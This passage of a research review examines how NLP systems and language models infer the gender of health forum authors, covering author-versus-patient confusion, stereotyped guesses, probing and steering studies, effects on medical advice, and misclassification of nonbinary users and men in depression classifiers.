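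> (1) My heart has been racing at night since I came off the pill. (2) My brother had the same thing last year, and he ended up with a pacemaker. (3) His cardiologist told him that she had never seen it in someone so young. (4) He keeps telling me to get checked. (5) Is it worth asking for a heart monitor, or is this just anxiety?

| Sentence | Whose health it concerns | Gendered words | Whom they refer to |
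|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the author's | none | – |
| 2 | the brother's | "brother", "he" | the brother |
| 3 | the brother's | "his", "him" | the brother |
| 3 | the brother's | "she" | the cardiologist |
| 4 | the author's | "he" | the brother |
| 5 | the author's | none | – |

The only clue to the author's gender is "the pill" in sentence 1, which usually means the contraceptive pill, so the author is probably a woman. In sentence 2, "the same thing" means the brother has the author's symptom, so the post now has two patients. Sentence 3 adds a woman who isn't a patient. A reader can tell that "she" is the cardiologist because the brother is "him", and "someone so young" has to be the brother.

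Sentence 4 returns to the author's health, but its only gendered word still refers to the brother. Sentence 5 mentions nobody, but a reader understands that "this" means the author's racing heart because the author is asking for advice. A program that looks for a person in every sentence would find none in sentence 5, and one that carries over the last gendered word would choose "he".

GeM's masking changes sentence 3 to "MAN cardiologist told MAN that WOMAN had never seen it in someone so young". The whole post contains five MAN markers and one WOMAN marker, which refers to the doctor. If GeM output "woman", the label could be correct but based on the doctor's gender.

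A single gender label isn't enough for a post in which a woman says that she came off the pill, that her brother has a pacemaker, and that both of them have had a racing heart. The correct label is female for the person who came off the pill and male for the person with the pacemaker, but both labels are correct for a person with a racing heart.

### Rules for finding the main person

The rules in *Beyond Social Media Analytics* are meant to identify whom a post is about by picking the person mentioned most often. In one of the thesis's examples, the program counts five mentions of a mother, two of an endocrinologist and one of "I", so it correctly treats the post as being about the mother.

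The method fails on the post about the racing heart. After matching the pronouns, the program would count five mentions of the brother, four first-person words and two mentions of the cardiologist. It would therefore classify the post as being about the brother and record his gender for the author's account.

The mention of the pill might not correct this, because a medical term counts for only half as much as a gender taken from the narration. The thesis also assumes that such a term applies to the patient, no matter who is narrating. A man who writes about his own insomnia during his wife's pregnancy would therefore get a point for "female".

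The thesis never tested how well the program separates a poster's own experience from someone else's. Its test of 500 posts combined the two into one category, "experience", and measured only whether the program could distinguish experience from advice. The stated reason is that accounts of someone else's illness were relatively rare in the data. That may be true, but on the Italian forums such accounts made up a quarter or more of threads.

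### Telling the author's illness from someone else's

Other researchers have studied the distinction between self and other without inferring gender. Karisani and Agichtein's annotators marked it in every relevant tweet, but their classifier merged the two categories. It detects only whether a tweet reports that a particular person is ill, with an average F1 of 0.695. This suits someone counting reports of heart attacks, since a grandfather's heart attack counts as much as the user's own. But a researcher who adds gender inference to such a classifier still has to determine who had the heart attack.

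The distinction isn't always easy for people either. *Multi-task Learning for Personal Health Mention Detection on Social Media* (2022) describes SELF2020, a collection of 6,550 posts from a health forum, Facebook, Reddit and Twitter. Each post is labelled "no", "possible" or "clear" according to whether its writer discloses medical information about themselves. The "possible" label allows for posts in which a reader suspects that the writer is the patient but can't be sure.

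Language models can do very well when the question is narrow. Biswas and Uzuner (2025), in *Mason NLP-GRP at #SMM4H-HeaRD 2025*, describe a system for a contest to recognize tweets by people who have a relative with dementia. They fine-tuned two small open models, and their entry reached an F1 of 0.954 on the test set. The organizers' baseline, an older model, scored slightly higher, at 0.962. About two thirds of the tweets in the training data were positive, so labeling every tweet positive would give an F1 of about 0.80.

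Their simplest prompt asked whether the author has a family member with dementia. Another told the model to identify pronouns and family terms first and then decide whose relative was ill. With the second prompt, F1 on the validation set fell from 0.946 to 0.863 for one model and from 0.944 to 0.892 for the other. Both models have only 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the result may not apply to larger ones.

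The errors that Biswas and Uzuner describe resemble GeM's. In one tweet, the author writes that dementia runs in the family, mentions a sister and ends with "guess who got the dementia". That could mean the author or the sister, and the model wrongly identified the author as having a relative with dementia. In another, the ill man is "your mom's 80 year old dad". The model failed to identify him as the author's grandfather, apparently because this required combining two relationships and reading "your" as "my".

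Even a correct "yes" in this contest shows only that someone in the post author's family has dementia. That person could be a mother or a grandfather. To find the patient's gender, the program would also have to identify the relative, which is harder.

### Can language models keep people apart?

*Robust Pronoun Fidelity with English LLMs* (Gautam, Bingert and colleagues, 2024) uses pronouns to test whether language models can keep track of two people, a basic reading skill. Its short texts introduce a person with a pronoun and later leave a gap where the same pronoun belongs. For example, a text might introduce an accountant with "her" and later leave out the pronoun in a sentence about the accountant's charges. In harder versions, one or more sentences about another person, such as a taxpayer whose pronoun is "their", come between the introduction and the gap.

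All 37 model versions tested, from nine families, did better than chance on posts that mentioned no one else, and the best reached 95 percent accuracy. Adding a single sentence about someone else lowered accuracy by an average of 34 percentage points. Two people who did the same task with up to five such sentences were each right 99.8 percent of the time.

RoBERTa, the model from which GeM's encoders started, was among those with a large drop. Adding a second person can therefore make a model perform worse even when the text is short, grammatical and unambiguous, and the IUD post is longer, less grammatical and more ambiguous. GeM may still fail for a different reason, because it had further training and answers a different question.

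*GRUFF* (2026) ran a similar test in German and found that sentences about another person still lowered performance dramatically, even though German marks gender in more places than English does. In the vast majority of errors, the model repeated the other person's pronoun. A program makes a similar mistake when it infers an author's gender from a mention of a grandfather.

Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, looked inside ten newer models to find out why they make such mistakes. In one of their texts, a technician goes by "they", and the next sentence is about a customer who goes by "she". The text then asks for the technician's pronoun. Each possible answer corresponds to a different mechanism:

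- **Binding** gives "they", because the model has linked the technician to the pronoun in the text.
- **Recency** gives "she", because that was the last pronoun mentioned.
- **Stereotype** gives "he", because the model associates technicians with men.

Trinley and colleagues ran a model on two texts, copied part of its internal activity from one run into the other, and checked whether the answer changed as it would if the model used a given mechanism. They found evidence of all three mechanisms in the models they examined this way. No single mechanism explained the models' answers, but a combination of the three accounted for between 91 and 99.5 percent of them. A model can therefore contain the correct link between a person and a pronoun and still give the wrong answer, because another mechanism outweighs it.

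If similar mechanisms operate when a model classifies a health post, sentence order could affect the answer. In the post about the racing heart, the last gendered word before the final question is "he". Giving more weight to recent words would push the model toward "man", but to get the writer's gender right, it has to link the pill in the first sentence to "I". A researcher could test this by moving the sentences about the brother to the beginning and checking whether the answer changes.

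These tests probably make current models look worse than they are. Gautam and colleagues used models from 2024 or earlier, and Trinley and colleagues used models with at most 72 billion parameters, which are well behind the best models of late 2026. The tests also required a pronoun, whereas a researcher can ask a current model directly whose illness a post describes. None of the tests measured how often a model confuses the author with the patient in real health posts, so current models' error rate on that task is unknown.

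Confusion between people can also carry over into later conversations. Some AI assistants store facts about their users and add them to later prompts. *Stale, Misattributed, or Late* (2026) tested such a memory containing 13,435 facts from ten long conversations, some of which involved speakers with the same name. When a question was about one of those speakers, 54.3 percent of the prompts included a fact from another speaker's conversation. Filtering the facts by conversation partner reduced the share to 30.1 percent.

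The shared names made this test unusually hard, and it was not about health. But the filter would be of little use to a woman who asks an assistant about her own migraines one week and her father's prostate the next. Both sets of facts come from her, so the assistant has to record who each fact is about.

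## What do language models assume when the text gives no clue?

When a text contains no evidence of its author's gender, many language models will still name one if asked. Which gender they name depends on the model and the task. Here is an invented post of this kind:

> I've had a dull headache since Sunday and ibuprofen isn't helping. Is it safe to take paracetamol as well?

Most of the errors described so far came from misreading evidence, such as taking a grandfather's gender for his grandchild's. This post contains no evidence of its author's gender, so the correct answer to "What is the author's gender?" is "unknown". A guess might be right, but it can only come from what the model has learned about people in general.

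### Neutral questions

Panda, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *DAIQ*, tested 18 models on 212 questions that give no explicit sign of who is asking. They prompted each model to look for clues and then choose the asker's gender, race, income level, location and education. The questions cover education, finance, healthcare, hospitality, media and technology. The healthcare questions include how to schedule an appointment online and how to recover from surgery.

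The main measure is the *response rate*, the share of questions for which a model names a gender instead of abstaining:

response rate = questions with a gender named / all questions

The ideal rate is 0. GPT-4.1 Mini (which the paper's charts call GPT-4.1), Claude 3.5 Haiku and Grok-4 came close to 100 percent and mostly answered "male". GPT-5 almost always abstained. For three models, the sample sizes in a follow-up test show how the answers divided:

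| Model | "Male" | "Female" | No gender | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 157 | 53 | 2 | 99% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 105 | 64 | 43 | 80% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57 | 82 | 73 | 66% |

Gemini answered "female" more often than "male", so the male default was common but not universal. A default can also be less accurate than a coin toss. If GPT-4.1 Mini still guessed "male" about 75 percent of the time on posts without clues from DailyStrength, where about 83 percent of users were women, it would be right only about a third of the time (0.75 × 17% + 0.25 × 83%).

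The models also had to explain their guesses. They often gave no real reason for "male", or called it a neutral assumption. They usually justified "female" by citing caregiving, empathy or planning. For a question about what to know before going on a cruise, one explanation for "female" was that women prefer to plan leisure travel in advance.

On average, models guessed a gender about as often for healthcare questions as for the other five topics, but they differed more in which gender they named for healthcare, finance and travel. Their explanations often assigned a job to the person asking, treating nurses, medical assistants and pharmacists as women and surgeons and anesthesiologists as men. One model's explanations mention a prenatal professional, so at least one question was probably about prenatal care, which is not a gender-neutral topic. The published healthcare examples are also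 about appointments, insurance and recovery, not the personal symptoms that people describe on forums.

Response rates barely changed when Panda and colleagues varied the *temperature*, which controls how random a model's answers are, so the guesses weren't random. Qwen2.5-3B guessed often and the much larger Qwen2.5-72B rarely guessed gender, but some mid-sized models guessed more than larger ones.

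### When the prompt asks for a guess

The prompt listed only "Male" and "Female" under gender and included the instruction to "decide on the best options". A model that answers "male" may simply be following that instruction to guess.

Panda and colleagues reply that they asked directly to expose tendencies that might otherwise stay hidden when people use the models. They argue that because the questions contain no evidence, a model should abstain anyway, and any guess must come from learned correlations. They add that human annotators would generally withhold judgment.

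This reply is only partly convincing. GPT-5 abstained under the same prompt, so the wording didn't force models to guess. But a model's guess when asked for a gender doesn't show that it had already assumed one. Panda and colleagues also report no test of how people respond to these questions.

On a similar task, some people guess rather than withhold judgment. In *Investigating Gender Stereotypes in Large Language Models via Social Determinants of Health*, nine participants at a French university rated patients' gender from facts such as occupation and marital status, and could choose "uncertain". Four mostly gave neutral ratings, while five relied on stereotypes. Occupation is at least weak evidence of gender, so these participants had more evidence than someone reading a question about cruises.

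In a second prompt, Panda and colleagues told models not to rely on stereotypes and to answer "Unknown" if there were no clear clues. Guesses about gender and race almost disappeared, and most of the remaining guesses were about education. A high response rate under the original prompt is therefore weak evidence of how often a program will guess when its instructions allow "unknown".

A medical study found a similar effect of wording. Tsintsiper, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning*, wrote 50 case descriptions in which the patient's sex should not affect the initial diagnosis. They left the sex out and had four models guess it ten times per case, first with only "male" and "female" as answers and then with the option to abstain. These are the results at a middle temperature setting:

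| Model | Answered "female" when it had to choose | Abstained when it could |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 70% | 100% |
| DeepSeek | 61% | 58% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59% | 84% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 36% | 80% |

GPT-4o mini leaned most strongly toward "female" when it had to choose, but never guessed when it could abstain. DeepSeek still guessed in 42 percent of cases even when it was allowed to abstain.

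### Male is not always the default

Three of these four models leaned toward "female", the opposite of the usual result in *DAIQ*. The labels depended strongly on medical specialty. All four models labeled every psychiatry, rheumatology and hematology patient female and every cardiology and urology patient male. These results are weak evidence about whole specialties, because the 50 cases covered 44 specialties, an average of little more than one case each. A model could reach 100 percent for a specialty by giving the same answer ten times about one patient.

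The French study tested nine models on 958 real patient records with gendered wording removed. Most of the models leaned toward "male", although 48 percent of the patients were women. The two general Qwen2.5 models mostly avoided guessing. Larger models with extra medical training leaned slightly further in the same direction as the models they were built from.

*Personalization Without Stereotyping* (2026) found that when models had no information about the user's gender, they tended to prefer answers aimed at women on health and product questions. The models had to choose between answers that were equally suitable except for content aimed at women or men. The paper calls the result puzzling.

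These tasks differ. In *DAIQ*, the model describes someone asking a question, in the two clinical studies it describes a patient, and in *Personalization Without Stereotyping* it chooses an answer for a user. A model could easily associate technical questions with men and health advice with women, so researchers can't safely assume that it will guess male more often than female when posts on their own forum give no clue.

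### Newer models

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have since superseded GPT-4.1 Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Grok-4, and GPT-5 has newer successors too. In *DAIQ*, GPT-5 abstained far more than the older GPT-4.1 Mini, and Claude Haiku 4.5 far more than the older Claude 3.5 Haiku. But newer models don't always guess less. Grok-4 came out only a few months after GPT-4.1 Mini and guessed almost as often.

None of the 18 models in *DAIQ* dates from 2026. The nearest evidence on a 2026 model is Xue and colleagues' test of GPT-6 Luna, which made no false positives in the 159 posts that stated no sex or gender. Its true error rate on such posts is therefore probably below about 2 percent. But the prompt prohibited inference, so the result shows that the model can follow such a rule and doesn't show what it would do without one.

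### Topics that override a stated gender

A model that declines to name a user's gender may still treat the user as a man or a woman. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, looked for such hidden assumptions in 14,000 scripted conversations. They tested the open models Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B. All three date from 2024 and have been superseded, but researchers can inspect their internal activity, unlike that of a closed model such as GPT-5.

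In each conversation, the simulated user said hello and then asked six times for advice about foods, drinks, hobbies or character traits. Only some users stated their gender at the start. The topics were either neutral, such as bread or watching movies, or stereotypically associated with a group, such as beer with men. The researchers collected most of these associations from 141 social science articles.

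To find out what gender a model had associated with the user, Neplenbroek and colleagues trained *linear probes*, simple classifiers that take a model's internal activity as input. If *h* is the list of numbers that represents this activity at one layer, the probe calculates a score for each gender *g*:

score(*g*) = *w_g* · *h* + *b_g*

The probe learns the weights *w_g* and the starting value *b_g* from introductions such as "Hi, I'm a woman", and it picks the answer with the highest score. One possible answer is "no information", which it learns from introductions that don't mention gender.

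When users hadn't stated a gender, Llama's probe almost never assigned one after neutral topics, but after six stereotypically female topics it classified the user as female in 20 percent of conversations. For Gemma, the share classified as female rose from about 36 to 93 percent. Gemma's starting figure is hard to interpret because its probe also assigned a gender in nearly all the neutral conversations, and Neplenbroek and colleagues describe its predictions there as increasingly random.

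Stating a gender helped, but it didn't always settle the matter. The table shows how often each method pointed to the gender associated with the topics instead of the one the user had stated:

| User's stated gender | Topics associated with | Llama, probe | Llama, indirect questions | Gemma, probe | Gemma, indirect questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | men | 38.6% | 6.1% | 29.4% | 7.8% |
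| Man | women | 28.6% | 3.4% | 41.4% | 8.6% |
| Nonbinary | women | 1.0% | 0.6% | 59.8% | 26.3% |
| Nonbinary | men | 19.5% | 6.2% | 56.4% | 23.4% |

Llama's probe gave the wrong gender in up to 38.6 percent of conversations, compared with 0.4 percent when a woman had discussed neutral topics. Gemma did even worse with nonbinary users, as its probe gave the gender associated with the topics more often than the one they had stated.

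Direct questions did not reveal these assumptions. When the user asked "What is my gender?", neither model ever named the gender associated with the topics. If the user hadn't stated a gender, the models usually replied that they had no access to personal data. If the user had stated one, Llama could repeat it. After stereotypically male topics, it correctly told women their gender 97.6 percent of the time, even though its probe classified them as male 38.6 percent of the time in the same conversations.

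Indirect questions made the assumptions easier to see. One was a request for a third-person story about the user's favorite hobby, which usually requires the model to choose "he" or "she". In one conversation, a man discussed stereotypically female hobbies such as clothing design, and Gemma treated him as a woman.

Llama's answers to the indirect questions also suggest that the probe's figures overstate the practical effect. Only 6.1 percent of these answers gave the wrong gender for women who had discussed stereotypically male topics, and about half of those errors would be expected after neutral topics too. The probe was trained on one-line introductions, so after a long conversation about beer it may partly be detecting a topic associated with men rather than an inference that the user is a man.

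### What steering can and cannot fix

Neplenbroek and colleagues then used the probes to change the models' internal activity, a technique called *steering*. They added a multiple of the probe's weights for the desired gender to the activity at ten layers:

*h*′ = *h* + *N* *w_g*

This raises the probe's score for that gender by *N* times the squared length of *w_g*, whatever the conversation was about. The researchers set *N* to 1 for Llama, 2 for OLMo and 200 for Gemma, whose probe weights were about a hundredth the size of Llama's.

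When users had stated their gender, steering the models toward it led all three to rate that gender as the most likely one in more than 77 percent of conversations, despite the stereotyped topics, and to mention it more often in their answers. But too much steering ruined the text. At an *N* of 500, Gemma's story about a hobby contained broken sentences, and at higher values it repeated the same few words.

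Steering worked much less well when users hadn't stated a gender and the researchers tried to move the model toward "no information". The share of indirect answers that mentioned the stereotyped gender fell by 5 to 7 percentage points for Gemma. For Llama it rose slightly, and for OLMo it rose by 6 points after stereotypically male topics. Adding a signal for "no information" may leave the signal from the stereotype in place.

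Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, tried removing that signal instead. They compared a model's activity in matched conversations with and without cues to a group, and calculated the average direction *u* of the difference. If *u* has length 1, subtracting the part of the activity that lies in this direction leaves none of it behind:

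*h*′ = *h* − (*u* · *h*) *u*

They tested this on movie recommendations from three small open models. The method often reduced stereotyped recommendations at least as well as telling the model to ignore demographics. That instruction sometimes made the stereotyping worse. Whether the method could remove one kind of cue without disturbing another depended on the model and the attribute. Both methods also require access to a model's internal activity, which users of a commercial chatbot don't have.

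### Does an inferred gender change health advice?

Panda and colleagues tested whether a model's guess about the asker's gender was connected to its plain answers. They compared each plain answer with the model's answers to the same question for a male and a female asker. If the model assumes the asker is a man, its plain answer should be closer to the one for men. For the 157 questions where GPT-4.1 Mini guessed "male", the plain answer's average distance was 0.93 from the version for men and 0.96 from the version for women. The other comparisons showed the same pattern, with gaps of 0.01 or 0.02.

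These numbers are puzzling because a distance near 1 usually means that two texts are almost unrelated, yet these texts answer the same question. Values around 0.93 would be normal for *similarity*, where a higher number means a closer match, and the result would then be reversed. Even if they are distances, the topic could explain the pattern. A question about mutual funds might produce both a dry answer and a guess of "male" without either causing the other.

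Studies of medical advice usually change the gender stated in a message. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) changed it in Reddit health posts and messages from cancer patients, after excluding conditions specific to one sex. They then asked four models, including GPT-4, whether the patient should manage at home, see a clinician or receive a resource such as a lab test.

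Removing all gender markers shifted the advice about managing at home by 7.4 percent on average, and swapping them shifted it by 7.8 percent. But typos shifted it by 7.0 percent and extra spaces by 6.4 percent. Much of the apparent effect of gender may therefore come from the models' sensitivity to any change in the text.

In the same study, the models were more likely to tell female patients to manage at home even after the researchers had removed the gender cues, according to MIT News' *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments*. The models may have inferred gender from what remained, such as writing style, but the women's and men's cases may also have differed medically. Gourabathina and colleagues also found gaps between patients a model guessed were female and those it guessed were male, but medical differences could explain these gaps too. For example,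 if a model guesses that heart patients are male, it will give "men" different advice because they have different symptoms.

*Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared how ten physicians and five models assessed cases before and after changes to gender or tone. In cases where the physicians' majority recommendation stayed the same, individual physicians' accuracy changed by less than 1 percentage point on average, while GPT-4o's fell by 3.6 points and DeepSeek-R1-32B's by 14.2. These averages combine gender and tone changes, and tone had the larger effect on some models. All five models date from 2025 or earlier.

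Tsintsiper and colleagues also had models list the five most likely diagnoses for patients who differed only in stated sex. Between 58 and 78 percent of the pairs of lists differed in at least one diagnosis. Some of these differences are probably due to chance, because the lists had less in common at higher temperatures. The study reports no comparison between two sets of lists for patients of the same sex.

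*Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* (2025) provides the most direct causal evidence. It located information about a patient's gender inside three open models and replaced it while they were running, which changed some of their clinical predictions, including a patient's risk of depression. Neplenbroek and colleagues showed that stereotyped topics can shift a model's internal representation of gender. Together, the two studies make it plausible that an inferred gender could change health advice, but neither tested whether a model infers gender from an ordinary health post and then gives different advice because of it.

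An inferred gender may well affect a model's answers less than a stated one. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) found that highly explicit cues to a user's identity changed models' answers more than subtle ones. *Personalization Without Stereotyping* found that models could identify a speaker's gender from their voice with high accuracy but made little use of it in their answers. Stating the speaker's gender, however, changed the answers sharply.

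## Who is misclassified, and how do the errors distort health findings?

A program that can label people only as "woman" or "man" misclassifies every nonbinary author it labels. Among women and men, it fails more often on people whose writing is unusual for their gender. These errors can change the result of a health study even if the program labels most people correctly. The errors of GeM, a system Lokala and colleagues built to infer patients' gender, would make a group of patients that is 90 percent women appear to be 77 percent women.

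### Authors the categories leave out

Jaiswal, Verma and Mukherjee (2023), in *Auditing Gender Analyzers on Text Data*, tested three online tools that infer an author's gender from text. None can label an author "nonbinary". uClassify returns "male" or "female", Readable can also return "neutral", and HackerFactor's Gender Guesser can also return "unknown".

The researchers collected 660,000 Reddit comments and about 2 million Tumblr posts. On Tumblr, they took each blogger's gender from the gender or pronouns in their profile. On Reddit, commenters had stated their own gender for just over 20 percent of the comments. For the rest, the researchers assumed the commenter's gender from the forum. Three of the forums were for men, two for women and seven for nonbinary people.

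The table gives the share of women's and men's texts that each tool classified correctly:

| Tool | Women, Reddit | Men, Reddit | Women, Tumblr | Men, Tumblr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| uClassify | 95% | 13% | 89% | 16% |
| Readable | 55% | 41% | 46% | 37% |
| Gender Guesser | 59% | 55% | 54% | 43% |

Overall accuracy was about 50 percent, although the claimed accuracy of both Readable and HackerFactor was at least 70 percent. uClassify classified most women correctly only because it classified nearly everyone as a woman.

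uClassify also answered "female" for more than 91 percent of the texts by nonbinary authors. "Female" was Readable's most common answer for them too, at over 47 percent. Gender Guesser divided them almost evenly, and the paper contradicts itself about which platform leaned which way. Jaiswal and colleagues conclude that the tools reinforce a belief that nonbinary people are effeminate. The uClassify result is weak evidence for this, because the same tool called 87 percent of men's Reddit comments female. It probably has a strong default rather than a particular view of nonbinary authors.

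A tool that labels every author as a woman or a man misclassifies all nonbinary authors. If they make up 3 percent of a health forum's authors, counting them all as women changes the share of women by at most 3 percentage points. But a study that uses the tool will find no nonbinary patients, however many of them report a symptom.

### Does a third category solve the problem?

Jaiswal and colleagues argue that developers can address such biases by training an ordinary model on more inclusive data. They fine-tuned BERT to choose between "male", "female" and "nonbinary":

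| Training data | Test data | Accuracy, everyone | Accuracy, nonbinary authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | Reddit | 84% | 93% |
| Tumblr | Tumblr | 67% | 66% |
| Reddit | Tumblr | 37% | 33% |
| Tumblr | Reddit | 38% | 75% |
| Tumblr, then 5,000 Reddit comments per gender | Reddit | 77% | 90% |
| Reddit, then 5,000 Tumblr posts per gender | Tumblr | 52% | 62% |

They emphasize the 77 percent in the fifth row because a real platform might have only a few thousand labeled texts of its own. But the same procedure reached only 52 percent in the other direction. With no examples from the new platform, accuracy was 37 or 38 percent, barely above the 36 percent a program would get by always naming one of the two larger groups.

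The high scores on Reddit may also come from the topic of the comments. In one of the paper's examples, a nonbinary commenter explains that people may use both "he/him" and "they/them" pronouns. Such comments are common on forums about being nonbinary, and a model can learn to recognize the subject without learning anything about how nonbinary people write. A nonbinary person who asks a health forum about a sprained ankle will probably not mention pronouns. The researchers also tested ChatGPT, without training it on their labels, on 1,500 comments from each platform. It was right 76 percent of the time on Reddit but only 40 percent on Tumblr, which suggests that the Reddit comments were easier to classify.

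When few authors on a forum are nonbinary, a model can label more people nonbinary incorrectly than correctly. Suppose 200 of 10,000 authors are nonbinary, and a model identifies 90 percent of them but also labels 5 percent of women and men nonbinary (all figures except the 90 percent are invented). It would apply the label correctly to 180 people and incorrectly to 490, so nearly three quarters of the people it labels nonbinary would not be. Jaiswal and colleagues' tests hide this problem because 27 percent of the texts came from nonbinary authors.

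Some critics object to inferring gender at all, however many categories a program has. Fosch-Villaronga, Poulsen and colleagues (2021), in *A little bird told me your gender*, summarize this position from 2018 papers by Hamidi, Scheuerman and Branham and by Keyes. The critics argue that gender identity is mainly internal and subjective, so a program can't recognize it from outside and has to rely on stereotypes about how each group behaves. They also argue that many people find misgendering by a machine more harmful than misgendering by a person. Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues recommend that Twitter ask users for their gender and, if they decline, not infer it without their consent.

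A third category makes a correct answer possible for nonbinary authors, but it doesn't answer this objection, since the model still has to infer who they are from assumptions about how they write. The objection has much less force when an author writes "I'm nonbinary", because a program that records this is repeating a self-description. The critics propose asking people instead, which a researcher with ten-year-old posts from anonymous accounts can't do, though that researcher can still record "unknown". A third category is therefore worth having for authors who state their gender, but Jaiswal and colleagues' results give little reason to trust it for the others.

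### A survey of Twitter users

Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues also measured how often Twitter's own guesses were wrong. Over four days in May 2020, 109 people answered a survey the researchers advertised on Twitter. The researchers told them where in their account settings to find the gender Twitter had recorded, and 21 of them (19 percent) said it was wrong.

| Group | Respondents | Wrong gender |
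|---|---|---|
| Straight men | 25 | 2 (8%) |
| Straight women | 37 | 6 (16%) |
| Gay men | 24 | 6 (25%) |
| Bisexual women and men | 9 | 2 (22%) |

Twitter also had the wrong gender for three nonbinary respondents. According to the paper's text, they were the only nonbinary people in the survey, but its table lists four.

The researchers predicted that Twitter would label gay men as women more often than straight men, and they report that the survey confirmed this. The numbers are too small to support that conclusion. If Twitter were equally likely to mislabel gay and straight men, at least six of the eight errors would still fall on gay men about 11 percent of the time. The prediction is still plausible, since a program that relies on mentions of a husband or boyfriend would make this mistake. But Twitter used account information, clicks on links and cookies as well as text, so the survey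 can't show what caused the errors.

The overall figure of 19 percent could be too high or too low for Twitter as a whole. It could be too high because nearly half of the respondents were not straight, and they reported more errors than straight respondents did. If only one user in ten were not straight, the same error rates would give an overall rate of about 14 percent. The figure could be too low because 16 respondents said they had given Twitter their gender, so Twitter probably didn't have to infer it. Without them, the gender was wrong for 20 of 93 people, or 22 percent. Another 61 percent of respondents couldn't remember whether they had provided it.

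### Writing that doesn't fit the pattern

Some people are hard for both programs and human readers to classify. For *Why Gender and Age Prediction from Tweets is Hard*, Nguyen, Trieschnigg and colleagues (2014) created an online game with tweets by 200 Dutch Twitter users. Players saw 20 to 40 tweets by one person and guessed the writer's gender, which annotators had already looked up in profiles and other social media accounts. Players made an average of 210 guesses about each user, and most of the guesses were wrong for 32 of the 200 users, or 16 percent.

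One of the 32 was a 16-year-old boy who tweeted hearts and messages such as "loveyou". Of the 181 players who saw his tweets, 77 percent thought a girl had written them. He mostly wrote to female friends, and Nguyen and colleagues suggest he may have adapted his style to theirs. A 40-year-old woman joked about falling flat on her face and about the Dutch cabinet falling too, and only 46 percent of players correctly guessed that she was a woman.

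A program that counted words was wrong about roughly 62 of the users, and most players had also misjudged 21 of them. Only about 10 people would be in both groups if the errors were unrelated, so human readers and the program tend to misjudge the same people. Accuracy on these 21 users could improve, since the players saw few tweets and the program was simple. Current language models that can read hundreds of posts by one person may find clues to the gender of some of them.

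Bamman and colleagues trained a classifier on the 10,000 most common words in their Twitter data, and it correctly identified the gender of 88 percent of users. The people it misclassified had significantly fewer contacts of their own gender than other users did, which fits the case of the Dutch boy.

Wrong labels could also produce this pattern, because the labels came from first names. A woman who used a man's name would be labeled a man, so the classifier might correctly identify her as a woman and be marked wrong. If most of her friends were women, she would also seem to have few contacts of her own gender. Few names in the data were ambiguous, so wrong labels probably explain only part of the result.

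The kind of text can also affect who is misclassified. Bamman and colleagues cite a study by Herring and Paolillo in which women and men seemed to blog in different styles. Women more often wrote diaries, while men more often wrote blogs that linked to other sites, and the differences in style disappeared when the study compared blogs of the same kind. A post about living with an illness is more like a diary than a list of links, whoever writes it, so a program that has learned to associate diary-like writing with women could misclassify many of the men on a health forum.

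### Health classifiers that work less well for one gender

Even a researcher who knows everyone's gender can get a comparison wrong if the program that detects the illness works better for women than for men. Three studies have looked for such differences in programs that detect depression or emotion, and they got people's gender from very different sources.

Aguirre, Harrigian and Dredze (2021), in *Gender and Racial Fairness in Depression Research using Social Media*, tested classifiers that look for depression in a person's tweets. They used two existing datasets. The larger, Multitask, contains 1,400 people who had tweeted about being diagnosed with depression and 1,400 who had not. Neither dataset contained reliable information on gender or race, so the researchers inferred both from the tweets. These are the F1 scores for Multitask:

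| Group | Trained on all the data | Trained on equal numbers from each group |
|---|---|---|
| White women | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| Women of color | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| White men | 0.83 | 0.68 |
| Men of color | 0.45 | 0.48 |

The classifier's scores for white women and white men differ by only 0.01, but its scores for men of color are far below those of every other group. An audit that compared only women with men would have combined white men with men of color and understated the problem. Training on equal numbers narrowed the gaps, but mostly by making the classifier worse for the other three groups.

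The result doesn't hold in the smaller dataset, CLPsych, where the classifier did worst on women of color, with an F1 of 0.41, and reached 0.76 for men of color. The reversal suggests that the scores for people of color depend heavily on which few people each dataset includes. For example, the CLPsych training data contained no men whom the researchers had identified as Hispanic or Latino. Differences in language may also contribute. Earlier work had found that people with depression use "I" and "we" more often, but in Multitask this was not true of men of color.

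*Assessing Algorithmic Bias in Language-Based Depression Detection* (Junias, Kini and Chaspari, 2025) compared how well an older neural network and a language model detected depression. The data were transcripts of clinical interviews with 186 people, not social media posts, along with each participant's recorded gender and results on a standard depression questionnaire. The older network, Mental-RoBERTa, is a transformer with extra training on mental health texts. Among participants with depression, it identified 53 percent of the women and 39 percent of the men, while GPT-4o mini, given one example interview, identified 81 percent of the women and 74 percent of the men.

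The language model had higher recall and a smaller gap. The paper describes the remaining 7-point gap as statistically significant, but its table gives a p-value of 0.070, above the usual threshold of 0.05. Only 19 men and 23 women in the dataset had depression, so the classification of a single man changes recall for men by about 5 points.

More seriously, the fairness score that Junias and colleagues used ignores people without depression whom the model labels as depressed, because the score is 1 minus the difference in recall between women and men. The paper doesn't report the rate of these false alarms, but readers can calculate it from *balanced accuracy*, the average of recall and the share of people without depression whom the model classifies correctly. For men, balanced accuracy was 0.69 and recall was 0.74, so the model correctly classified 64 percent of those without depression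 and labeled the other 36 percent as depressed.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Had depression, according to the questionnaire | 27% | 19% |
| Recall of GPT-4o mini | 81% | 74% |
| False alarms among people without depression | 23% | 36% |
| Share the model would call depressed | 39% | 43% |

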